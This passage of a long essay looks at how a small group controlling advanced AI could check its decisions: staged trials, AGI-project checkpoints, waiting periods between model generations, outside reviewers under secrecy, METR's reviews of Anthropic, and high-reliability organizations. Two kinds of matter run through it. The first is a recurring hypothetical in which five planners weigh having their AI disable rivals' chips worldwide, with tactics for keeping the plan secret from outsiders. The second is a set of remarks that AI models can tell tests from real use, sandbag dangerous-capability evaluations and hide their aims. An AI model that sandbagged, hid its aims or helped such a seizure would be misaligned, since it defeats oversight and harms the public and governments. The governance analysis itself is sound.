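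These examples favour delay because the information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, people can get the information only by doing some of the thing they are unsure about, which strengthens the case for doing a little. An oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. Fisher and Hanemann think dependent learning is less common than it looks, since people can often study what a development would destroy without starting to build.

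A controlling group could sort its own doubts the same way. The five people can investigate how close their rival is without disabling any chips, so their doubt about the rival is no reason to start disabling them. They may be able to test whether their AI disables only the chips they name by letting it disable a few. If a few are enough, the trial commits them to little, but if they would have to disable half the world's chips to find out, it would be nearly as irreversible as the full plan.

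### A trial that makes a bad bet worth taking

Suppose an action has an 80% chance of a benefit of 1 and a 20% chance of a harm of 10. Its expected value is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the group should refuse it if doing nothing is worth zero.

Now suppose the group can first run a small trial, which lowers the plan's value by 0.1, and goes ahead only if the trial finds no danger. If the action is dangerous, the trial detects this 75% of the time. It never raises a false alarm, so the group still gets the 0.8 from the cases in which the action is sound. The chance of a missed danger is 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%, which lowers the expected value by 0.5. The staged plan is worth 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.2, so it is worth starting, although the action was not worth taking without the trial.

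The advantage disappears if the trial is slightly worse at exposing the danger. If the trial exposes it with probability d, the plan is worth 0.8 − 2(1 − d) − 0.1, which is negative when d is below 65%. Other changes to the example have as large an effect.

| Version of the plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| No trial | −1.2 |
| One trial, as described | +0.2 |
| A second such trial that makes independent mistakes | +0.49 |
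| A second such trial that misses the same dangers as the first | +0.12 |
| One trial that also wrongly condemns 25% of sound actions | 0 |
| One trial, but the group ignores half of the warnings | −0.55 |

The required detection rate rises steeply with the size of the harm. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, the trial has to expose 96.5% of dangers, and at −1,000, 99.65%. So staging helps most with large but bounded harms. For an action that might kill everyone, a trial that works fairly well is not nearly good enough, unless doing nothing is almost as dangerous.

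### When passing a trial means something

The example assumes that the early step resembles the late one, that the evidence arrives before the next step, and that the group is still willing to stop.

Testing in stages can fail if the early tests are a poor guide to later ones, or if the next step starts before the results of the last one appear. Both happened in a London drug trial in March 2006. Doctors gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than monkeys had tolerated. But some of the monkeys' immune cells lacked the molecule on which the antibody acts, so the monkeys' tolerance was a poor guide to how people would react. The doctors also dosed the men about ten minutes apart, though the reaction took about an hour to appear. By then all six had received the drug. They went into intensive care with failing organs, but survived. If the doctors had waited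 a day after dosing the first man, they would have harmed one person instead of six. European regulators later recommended such gaps.

The comparison with drugs could fail because, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, an AI model may be able to tell a test from real use, and may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities or hide its aims. The danger would then appear only at the stage where the model could do real harm, however many small steps came before. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that they were testing it.

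A group using the 75% trial should begin only if it is willing to stop in at least 87% of the cases in which the trial exposes a danger. Small steps can make stopping harder by building momentum. Training the Cuban exiles looked like a preliminary step that committed Kennedy to nothing, but disbanding them later began to seem dangerous.

Some momentum is rational. Once the group in the example has committed to its trial, going ahead is worthwhile even if the trial catches only 60% of dangers, because the 0.1 can't be recovered. Harmful momentum comes from escalation of commitment, or from judging each step separately. Ten steps that each carry an independent 2% risk of disaster carry about an 18% risk together, yet a group could find each step acceptable. At each vote, the group should estimate the combined risk of all remaining steps as well as the risk of the next one.

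### How projects with gates have turned out

Drug development is the best-documented staged process. A drug is tested on perhaps dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of people before regulators decide whether to approve it. An industry analysis of the years 2006–2015 implies that, of every 100 drugs entering the first phase, about 63 reached the second, 19 the third and 10 the market. The gates between phases therefore stop most drugs before the large trials. But companies often drop a drug because it doesn't work or won't sell, so the figures don't measure how well the gates detect danger.

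Smaller trials miss many problems. In the same figures, about 42% of the drugs that passed the second phase failed the third. Of the 222 new treatments that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010, 71 later needed a new safety warning or withdrawal. Regulators can still add a warning to a drug after a million people have taken it, but a controlling group may have no similar chance to correct an error after its final step.

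In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, compared weapons programmes that had respected a gate, by waiting for their main technologies to mature before starting full development, with programmes that had not. Development costs had grown by about 5% on average in those that waited, and by about 35% in those that did not. The comparison is rough, because programmes that start with immature technology are probably more ambitious and would have overrun more anyway.

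Investors who fund start-ups in successive rounds can stop at each one. In a 2007 study of American venture capital firms, the management researcher Isin Guler found that the more rounds a firm had taken part in, the less likely it was to drop a company, even as the expected returns fell. The formal decision at each round became a weaker check over time, even for professionals with money at stake. This seems the most worrying result for a controlling group, whose last decision point matters most.

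Stricter gates also have a drawback. Rajesh Sethi and Zafar Iqbal reported in 2008 that strict reviews made product teams less flexible, so they learned less, and that this hurt the most novel products. A team that must meet criteria written at the start has little reason to explore a problem the criteria don't cover. The studies cited here measured sales, returns and cost overruns, so they support the general idea of staging much better than they support any particular design for a dangerous technology.

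### Checkpoints for a government AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government AGI project includes gates as well as emergency halts. For each model, the project would need approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- before the main training run begins
- after that run, before the further training that shapes the model's behaviour
- before the project uses the model internally, for instance to speed up research
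- before each extension of the model's access to systems, data or computing power

At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A board of technical experts would then have to approve the next step by a supermajority, though a simple majority would be enough for reversible, lower-risk decisions, such as adopting a new test. A separate team would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe if the project went on to the next checkpoint. It would also forecast the risk several steps ahead, which could help with the problem of many small risks adding up.

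The order of the checkpoints makes sense because the early steps are easier to undo. The project can delete a half-trained model, but a model with access to many systems might have copied itself elsewhere or influenced the people who supervise it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that even training may not be safe, so the first approval also needs careful review.

The supermajority may protect less than it seems to, because all the board members would read the same safety case, and an error in it could mislead them all.

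People can also write a safety case to confirm what they already believe. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, completed not long before the fire, had missed the danger, and that the people who produced it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The board could reduce this risk by paying a second team to write the case against each approval.

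Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that it may become possible to train very advanced models before anyone can produce a watertight safety case for them, and concludes that pauses are likely. A board that applied the rule honestly would probably have to pause its project at some point, for an unknown length of time, even if the project's purpose was to train such models first.

### A waiting period between AI generations

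Amodei proposed a simpler gate in November 2026. A company that trains a model much more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to keep AI systems from building ever better successors faster than people can follow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and used the time to fix over 18,000 security problems.

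This is closer to delay than to staging, because when the period ends, the company may go ahead without anyone's approval unless the agency has stepped in. The wait does give evidence time to arrive, which the London doctors did not allow. And since the wait bars only work on making future models more capable, a company could use the new model for safety research first and see how it behaves.

Several critics think the wait is much too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The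 delay is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Lifland (2026) views the idea more favourably in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He would like a longer wait and limits on the computing power companies may use for AI research. Gould and Bostock used a model built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so their estimate and his are not independent.

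The critics judge the 60-day wait by how long it postpones dangerous AI. As a checkpoint, it should also be judged by what a company could discover in that time that would make it stop, and Amodei's proposal leaves that mostly to the accompanying tests and the government's power to block a model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is closer to true staging, because it would let companies pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor the models. Yet according to 80,000 Hours, outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

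### Rivals, and actions with no small version

Every step takes time that rivals can use. OpenAI says that pausing the training of its most capable models in September 2026 materially hurt its competitive position. A controlling group could face a worse setback, because a small trial might reveal its plan and let others defend themselves.

In the worked example, suppose that doing nothing is worth −2, because the danger the group wants to remove is real and growing. Acting at once is better, at −1.2, and staging is better still, at −0.1, if the trial leaves the group free to act afterwards. Staging remains the best choice as long as the chance that the trial prevents the group from acting later is below 55%. Fear of rivals can therefore justify skipping the trial only if the group has good reason to think that a trial would probably ruin the plan.

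Pausing can even remove intermediate steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) describes the worry that hardware would keep improving during a pause in AI training, so that developers would make one large jump afterwards. Gradual progress lets people find and fix problems in weaker systems first, so it provides a kind of staging without anyone having to organise it. Whether a pause has this effect depends on whether it also limits hardware.

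Some actions can't be tried on a small scale first. Releasing even a few insects with a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, could in principle start the whole process. Researchers hoping to use a gene drive against malaria instead began by releasing sterile male mosquitoes in Burkina Faso in 2019. Sterile males can't pass on genes, so the release was safe but could not show how a gene drive would spread. The physicists who prepared the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, also could not try a smaller version first.

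The chip plan is nearly as hard to carry out in stages, since disabling one laboratory's chips would alert all the others. But the group could test the method on its own chips, connected to copies of the hospital and power systems it fears damaging. It could also replace permanent damage with a lock that expires after two days unless the group votes to renew it. If the rival turned out to be years away, or a hospital lost power, the group could let the lock expire and the chips would work again. The governments whose laboratories had stopped working would still remember the shutdown, however, and one of them might retaliate before the two days were up.

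## Outside review when the facts are secret

So far, only people who already knew about the chip plan have checked it. The five planners could learn a lot from an engineer who runs a power grid, or from a diplomat who knows how nuclear states react to sabotage, but anyone they tell might warn a rival or a government. Secrecy therefore tends to exclude the reviewers whose mistakes would differ most from the group's.

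### What a reviewer needs

An outside reviewer can stop a mistake only by passing four tests.

- Access: the reviewer can see the facts on which the decision rests, including those that weaken the case for it.
- Competence: the reviewer understands those facts well enough to find an error.
- Independence: the reviewer loses nothing by reporting the error.
- Consequence: the group has to do something about the report, such as wait or answer it in writing.

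Secrecy makes effective outside review harder. The people who hold the secret decide how much of it the reviewer needs to know. Few experts have a security clearance (official permission to see secret material), and those who do often can't ask a colleague about a point they don't understand. The group may be able to revoke the clearance of a reviewer it dislikes. Reviewers also can't complain in public if the group ignores them.

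A reviewer's competence and access to the facts mostly determine whether they find the flaw. Their independence affects whether the decision-makers hear about it, and the consequences attached to the review affect whether the decision-makers act. A reviewer who completely fails on any one of these four counts therefore won't prevent the error.

Sometimes a leader is almost the only person who knows the secret information. Ben-Zur describes how King Hussein of Jordan gave Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, highly sensitive intelligence at a secret meeting in September 1973. No procedure ensured that anyone would systematically test other interpretations of it, and Egypt and Syria attacked the following month.

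### Five ways of letting outsiders in

The US government has tried several kinds of reviewer for its secret decisions. JASON is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly professors with clearances, who spend part of each summer on technical questions from the Pentagon and other agencies. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board consists of private citizens who advise the president on how well the intelligence agencies work. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may inform only eight members of Congress: the party leaders and the senior members of the intelligence committees. The court that approves secret surveillance normally hears only the government's side, but since 2015 it has been able to call on a panel of cleared advocates to argue against the government or explain a difficult point. The two laboratories that design American nuclear warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore,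 check each other's work.

| Reviewer | Access | Competence | Independence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASON | Good on the question asked | High | Members elect new members, but agencies pay | Advice only |
| President's board | Broad | Varies with the appointees | The president appoints and dismisses | Advice only, though straight to the president |
| Eight members of Congress | A spoken briefing | Low without their staff | High | Little they can do without revealing the secret |
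| Court advocates | What the court thinks relevant | High on the law | The court chooses them | A judge has to rule |
| Rival weapons laboratory | Very good | Very high | Separate designers, same government department | Feeds into a yearly report on the weapons |

The briefings for eight members of Congress look like the weakest form of outside review. After September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency intercept some Americans' international communications without a warrant. Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a briefing on the programme in July 2003 and then sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that without staff or counsel to consult he felt unable to evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the programme continued.

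Lawyers inside the government got the programme changed eight months later. Justice Department officials had concluded that part of it lacked a legal basis and refused to sign its renewal. Bush renewed it without them, then altered it when several of them and the director of the FBI prepared to resign. The lawyers had seen far more than Rockefeller, knew the law, and could withhold something the President needed.

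Among the outsiders, the court advocates have the clearest record of changing a decision. Unlike a president receiving advice, a judge has to accept or reject an advocate's argument. In 2015 one advocate, Amy Jeffress, argued that the FBI had too much freedom to search intercepted messages for information about Americans. The judge disagreed, although he made the FBI report some of its searches. Advocates raised related objections in 2018, and a different judge ruled that the FBI's rules broke the law, partly because agents didn't have to record why they were searching for a particular American. An appeal court agreed in 2019, and the FBI changed its rules.

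The court also decides when to hear an advocate. It heard none on the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. An advocate might have missed them too, since much of the missing information was in files the court never saw.

JASON's advice has had mixed effects. In 1966 its scientists told the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that bombing North Vietnam had not measurably reduced its support for the war in the South, and proposed a barrier of electronic sensors instead. McNamara ordered the barrier, but the bombing went on for two more years, so the government adopted the proposal and mostly ignored the criticism. JASON may have had more influence in August 1995, when it concluded that the United States could maintain its nuclear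 weapons without small test explosions. About a week later President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on tests of any size. The heads of the weapons laboratories had also given him assurances, so his decision can't be credited to JASON alone.

JASON has also had to defend its independence. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency stopped funding JASON because the group refused to admit members the agency had proposed, and another Pentagon office took over the contract. When the Pentagon withdrew its support in 2019, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons stepped in to fund the group. JASON survived both times because it had more than one customer. Reviewers working for a controlling group would probably lack that protection, since the group would be their only customer.

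The president's board shows how easily a leader can lose a reviewer. In January 1961 an earlier version of the board told President Eisenhower it could not conclude that the CIA's covert operations as a whole had been worth their risk and cost. Its members resigned when the administration changed, and Kennedy didn't revive the board until May, after the Bay of Pigs. Four decades later the board's chairman, Brent Scowcroft, argued publicly against invading Iraq. President George W. Bush invaded anyway and did not reappoint him when Scowcroft's term ended.

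The board does better when it reviews past events. In 1990 it concluded that American intelligence had underrated Soviet leaders' fear of a surprise attack in 1983, and that the United States might have come closer to an accidental war than it realised. This correction was valuable for an agency that will face similar crises again, but a group with one irreversible decision to make can't use a review that arrives seven years later.

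Los Alamos and Livermore can review each other's work with little explanation because both have designed warheads since the 1950s. Neither has been able to settle a disagreement with a nuclear test since 1992. The law requires the laboratories' directors to have teams challenge their yearly assessments of the weapons. In 2015 a National Academies committee judged the laboratories' peer review healthy, though it worried that they had too little practice in competing on complete designs. Most of the results are secret, so outsiders can't count how often one laboratory's review has changed the other's conclusions. The two also rely on many of the same old test records, which could lead them to the same mistake.

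### Dissent from people who already know

A group can get some of the benefit of outside review without sharing its secrets with anyone new if it gives its own staff a formal way to disagree. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes two kinds of dissent channel in American agencies. A reporting channel ensures that leaders learn of an objection but hardly obliges them to respond. A resolution channel is supposed to settle the objection, and agencies tend to use one when the disputes are technical.

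Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions as a model for a government AGI project. An employee who thinks the agency has misjudged a safety question submits the objection in writing. A panel of three examines it, ideally people who know the subject and are outside the employee's chain of command. The panel sends its findings to a senior manager, who decides, and the employee can appeal.

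In one well-known case, Michael Peck, who had been the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued in 2013 that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. A panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. Another engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, warned about cracked steam-generator tubes for about ten years before an advisory committee agreed in 2001 that several of his concerns deserved more work. The process can evidently give a lone engineer a serious hearing, but it would need strict deadlines to be useful to a group that expects to act next week.

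Fear of retaliation has often kept people from using dissent channels, and agencies have occasionally retaliated even where their own rules forbade it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants dissenters to be able to stay anonymous by having a colleague present the objection and answer the panel's questions for them.

Having a surrogate present a colleague's objection would work better in a project with hundreds of engineers than in a small team, where only the two people who have read the informant's reports could raise an objection about the informant. The surrogate may also weaken the objection by sounding like a devil's advocate. It would probably help if the surrogate could confirm that a real colleague holds the view and has seen the relevant evidence.

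Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing the panel from the project's internal audit team. Its members would know the technology and already have access, but they would still work for the project. American law only partly protects dissenters. It covers contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which may be very hard to prove about an AI system that has not yet done harm. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely.

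### The Franck report

In June 1945, some of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs tried to use official channels to oppose a surprise attack on Japan. A committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, predicted that such an attack would destroy trust in the United States and set off an arms race. The committee proposed first showing the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island. When Franck joined the project, he had obtained a promise that he could put his views to someone at the highest level before the United States used the weapon.

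Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June but did not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago project, left it at Stimson's office with a covering note in which he pointed out that the report ignored the lives a quick end to the war might save. By then the committee advising Stimson had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Four senior physicists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, considered a demonstration of the bomb and reported on 16 June that they could propose none likely to end the war. The committee did not change its recommendation. Historians have found no good evidence that Stimson or President Truman ever read Franck's report.

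Franck's committee understood the bomb as well as almost anyone, though it knew little about the military and diplomatic situation. Most of all, it lacked influence over the decision. Franck had secured a hearing, but it had no date and nobody was required to answer him, so the report arrived after the advisers had made up their minds. The report may have been wrong. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, which fits the report's argument, but an arms race could also have followed a demonstration.

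Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI over its leadership, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that a petition from Leo Szilard, another member of the committee, also failed to reach Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

### How METR reviews Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR drafts of its report both with and without the passages it wanted to withhold from the public. METR also received a draft critique by Anthropic's own staff and interviewed key employees. Both sides revised their texts during the review. METR (2025) thought the redactions were justified on balance and agreed with the company's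 conclusion.

Later reviews were more critical. In March, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how well Anthropic's tests could detect bad intentions in a model, since the model might realise it was being tested. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that automated research posed very little risk. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests, and it expected Anthropic to correct the public version. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the October 2026 review followed the same pattern.

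METR has visibly changed what Anthropic writes. It is harder to say whether METR has changed the company's actions, because a company has little reason to change course when its reviewer rejects its argument but accepts its conclusion. That could be the right result if the models were safe, but it means these reviews haven't yet tested what Anthropic would do if METR told it to stop.

Redactions also limit what everyone else can learn from a review. METR's March review drew on five passages that the public could not read. Anthropic requested no specific redactions for the May review, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) relied partly on unpublished evidence, and METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included it in the report. Unlike redactions, omissions are not visible to readers.

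The most serious redactions were in METR's November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the public version left out some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, but outsiders could not see all the evidence they needed to check her opinion.

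A reviewer can partly make up for withheld material by stating how much it matters. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR declared that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

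In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work permanently inside Anthropic, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. In an essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. An evaluator who arrives only when a model is finished would miss much of this.

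In October six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three access levels. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

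According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic said an evaluator should have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. It can require redactions in a few categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Unlike a bank regulator, however, METR can only publish its findings and can't order changes.

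The terms were stricter in a pilot review at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher. Both researchers were accompanied on site and used devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the reviewers could not independently disclose any redactions.

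Even with good formal access, outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. If so, evaluators could learn less at OpenAI, whatever the company's reasons for the dismissals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that the laboratories have delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

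### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Outside audits are also part of the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether the company is keeping to the accord.

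The auditor reports to a board committee that can overrule the managers, an arrangement that METR's published reviews lack. But the government will not appoint a common auditor, and the accord specifies no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The commitments are also voluntary. President Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

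The government has shown that it can back a review with action. In June 2026 it used export controls to effectively take two of Anthropic's models off the market, then worked with the company on their security before letting them return. But in August the White House declined to publish its framework for reviewing new models, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). A secret standard might be good, but outsiders can't tell whether the government applies it well.

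### How much leak risk a reviewer is worth

An outside reviewer might catch a mistake but could also leak the plan. In the earlier illustration, 10% of plans are mistaken and the red team stops 17.5% of those. A reviewer who did as well would stop a mistaken plan in 1.75% of all cases. If a leak would do as much harm as a mistaken plan, the group should use the reviewer only if the chance of a leak is below 1.75%.

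Suppose the group binds itself to answer the reviewer, so that the chance of the criticism being heard and the chance of it being acted on both rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The acceptable leak risk then rises to about 4.5%. A group that worries about leaks therefore has a good reason to give its reviewers more power, since otherwise it takes the risk for very little benefit.

Extra reviewers soon stop being worth the risk. With those higher chances, a second reviewer who finds 70% of flaws independently of the first would prevent a disaster in another 1.3% of cases, and a third in another 0.4%. If each reviewer adds a 1% risk of a leak, the group should stop at two. False alarms, which are left out of these figures, would make every reviewer less valuable. The comparison also depends on a leak being as bad as a mistake. If it were only a tenth as bad, even the third reviewer would be well worth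 having.

Nobody knows how great the risk of a leak is, but insiders can leak secrets as well as outsiders. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, worked at Los Alamos. Reviewers do leak, as someone did with Team B's report. They can also be easier to steal from than the organisation they review. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

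AI companies particularly fear that evaluators will take trade secrets to a rival. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the precautions under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from evaluating two companies at once. Both would reduce leaks, but junior engineers may be less frank with an evaluator who is being watched, and an evaluator who sees only one company has nothing to compare it with.

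Saunders argues that the danger of leaks shouldn't automatically rule out outside review, and that anyone who invokes it should be able to name a specific threat based on current intelligence. Saunders also suggests asking outsiders about hypothetical cases before they become real. The five planners could ask grid engineers what would fail if a certain kind of chip stopped working, without mentioning that they intend to stop it. They could ask former diplomats how a nuclear state might respond to an unexplained loss of its data centres. The answers would probably expose two of the failures on the pre-mortem list at almost no risk. They couldn't expose a mistake in how the parts of the plan fit together, because no outsider would have seen the whole plan.

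Stix and colleagues propose limited disclosure instead. Before using an advanced system internally, a company would tell cleared staff and the relevant government agencies what the system can do, how it performed in tests and what safeguards it has. This adds few people who could leak the information, but gives the government a chance to object while the company can still change its plans.

### Chosen, paid and cleared by the group

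If the group picks the reviewers, pays them and controls their clearances, it is fair to object that they aren't outsiders. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

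METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In a field this small, most people competent to review an AI company will have friends or former colleagues there. They may also share the company's assumptions, and rules about payment would not change that.

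An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year trial with 473 plants, Esther Duflo and colleagues had some auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgment about whether an AI is safe.

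The power to withdraw a clearance can influence reviewers even if nobody uses it on them. In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three months later Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead. In 1954 the commission took away Oppenheimer's clearance, after charges that included his opposition to the bomb. Any scientist who advised on nuclear weapons after that knew what had happened to him. The government annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death.

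A controlling group could copy much of the Gujarat arrangement by having another body draw reviewers at random from a list of qualified people and pay them in full before they start. A second reviewer could recheck part of the first one's work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could serve as the body that draws reviewers. It was entitled to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when thezvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. Amodei's proposed legislation would go further by leaving mandatory tests to government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

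All of this has to be in place before the group needs it. Vetting and briefing a reviewer can take months, and a group that starts a week before it plans to act will end up asking people it already knows. If it has a decisive lead by then, no other body will be able to make it accept a reviewer it doesn't want.

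## High-reliability organizations and their critics

Some organizations do dangerous work every day and so keep permanent checks on themselves. Those that run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer accidents than expected are called high-reliability organizations. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study how a few of them avoided accidents. Their findings encouraged the view that good habits can prevent disasters almost indefinitely, which other researchers think is far too optimistic.

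### Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant

The Berkeley researchers studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), which ran a large power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The carriers puzzled them most. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a young crew that turns over almost completely about every forty months, yet lands jets on a short, rocking runway among fuel and live bombs.

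When a jet lands on an aircraft carrier, it hooks a cable braked by machinery below the deck, which sailors must adjust for each aircraft. If they set it for a heavier plane, it can tear the hook off, and if they set it for a lighter one, the jet can roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams set each of the four braking engines by hand, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening for a wrong setting. By April 1987, crews of the USS Enterprise had made about a million settings over 250,000 landings, with no recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced personnel estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years.

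Rank mattered less during flight operations than the researchers had expected. Officers planned the next day's flying by arguing with one another, and even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority to stop work. The crew trained constantly. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw the risks rise.

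The psychologist Karl Weick, who soon joined the project, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed such observations into five practices.

- Preoccupation with failure: people treat a small error as a possible sign of a larger problem.
- Reluctance to simplify: they distrust explanations that make an oddity go away.
- Sensitivity to operations: managers know what is happening where the work gets done.
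- Commitment to resilience: people prepare to contain the errors they fail to prevent.
- Deference to expertise: in an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank.

A group with these habits in 1961 might have taken Bissell's answer about the mountains as a sign that nobody had thought through the new landing site. It would probably also have given more weight to the Joint Chiefs' preference for the old one.

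### Choosing cases by their success

Most researchers in this field pick organizations they already believe to be reliable, then look for what those organizations do. Roberts admits this weakness in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Suppose 100 companies run dangerous plants, and each has a 5% chance of a disaster in ten years whatever it does. About 95 will have clean records. If all 100 hold daily drills, a researcher who visits only the safe ones will find drills everywhere and may credit the drills for the safety. To discover the mistake, the researcher would have to visit the other five or so, which held drills too.

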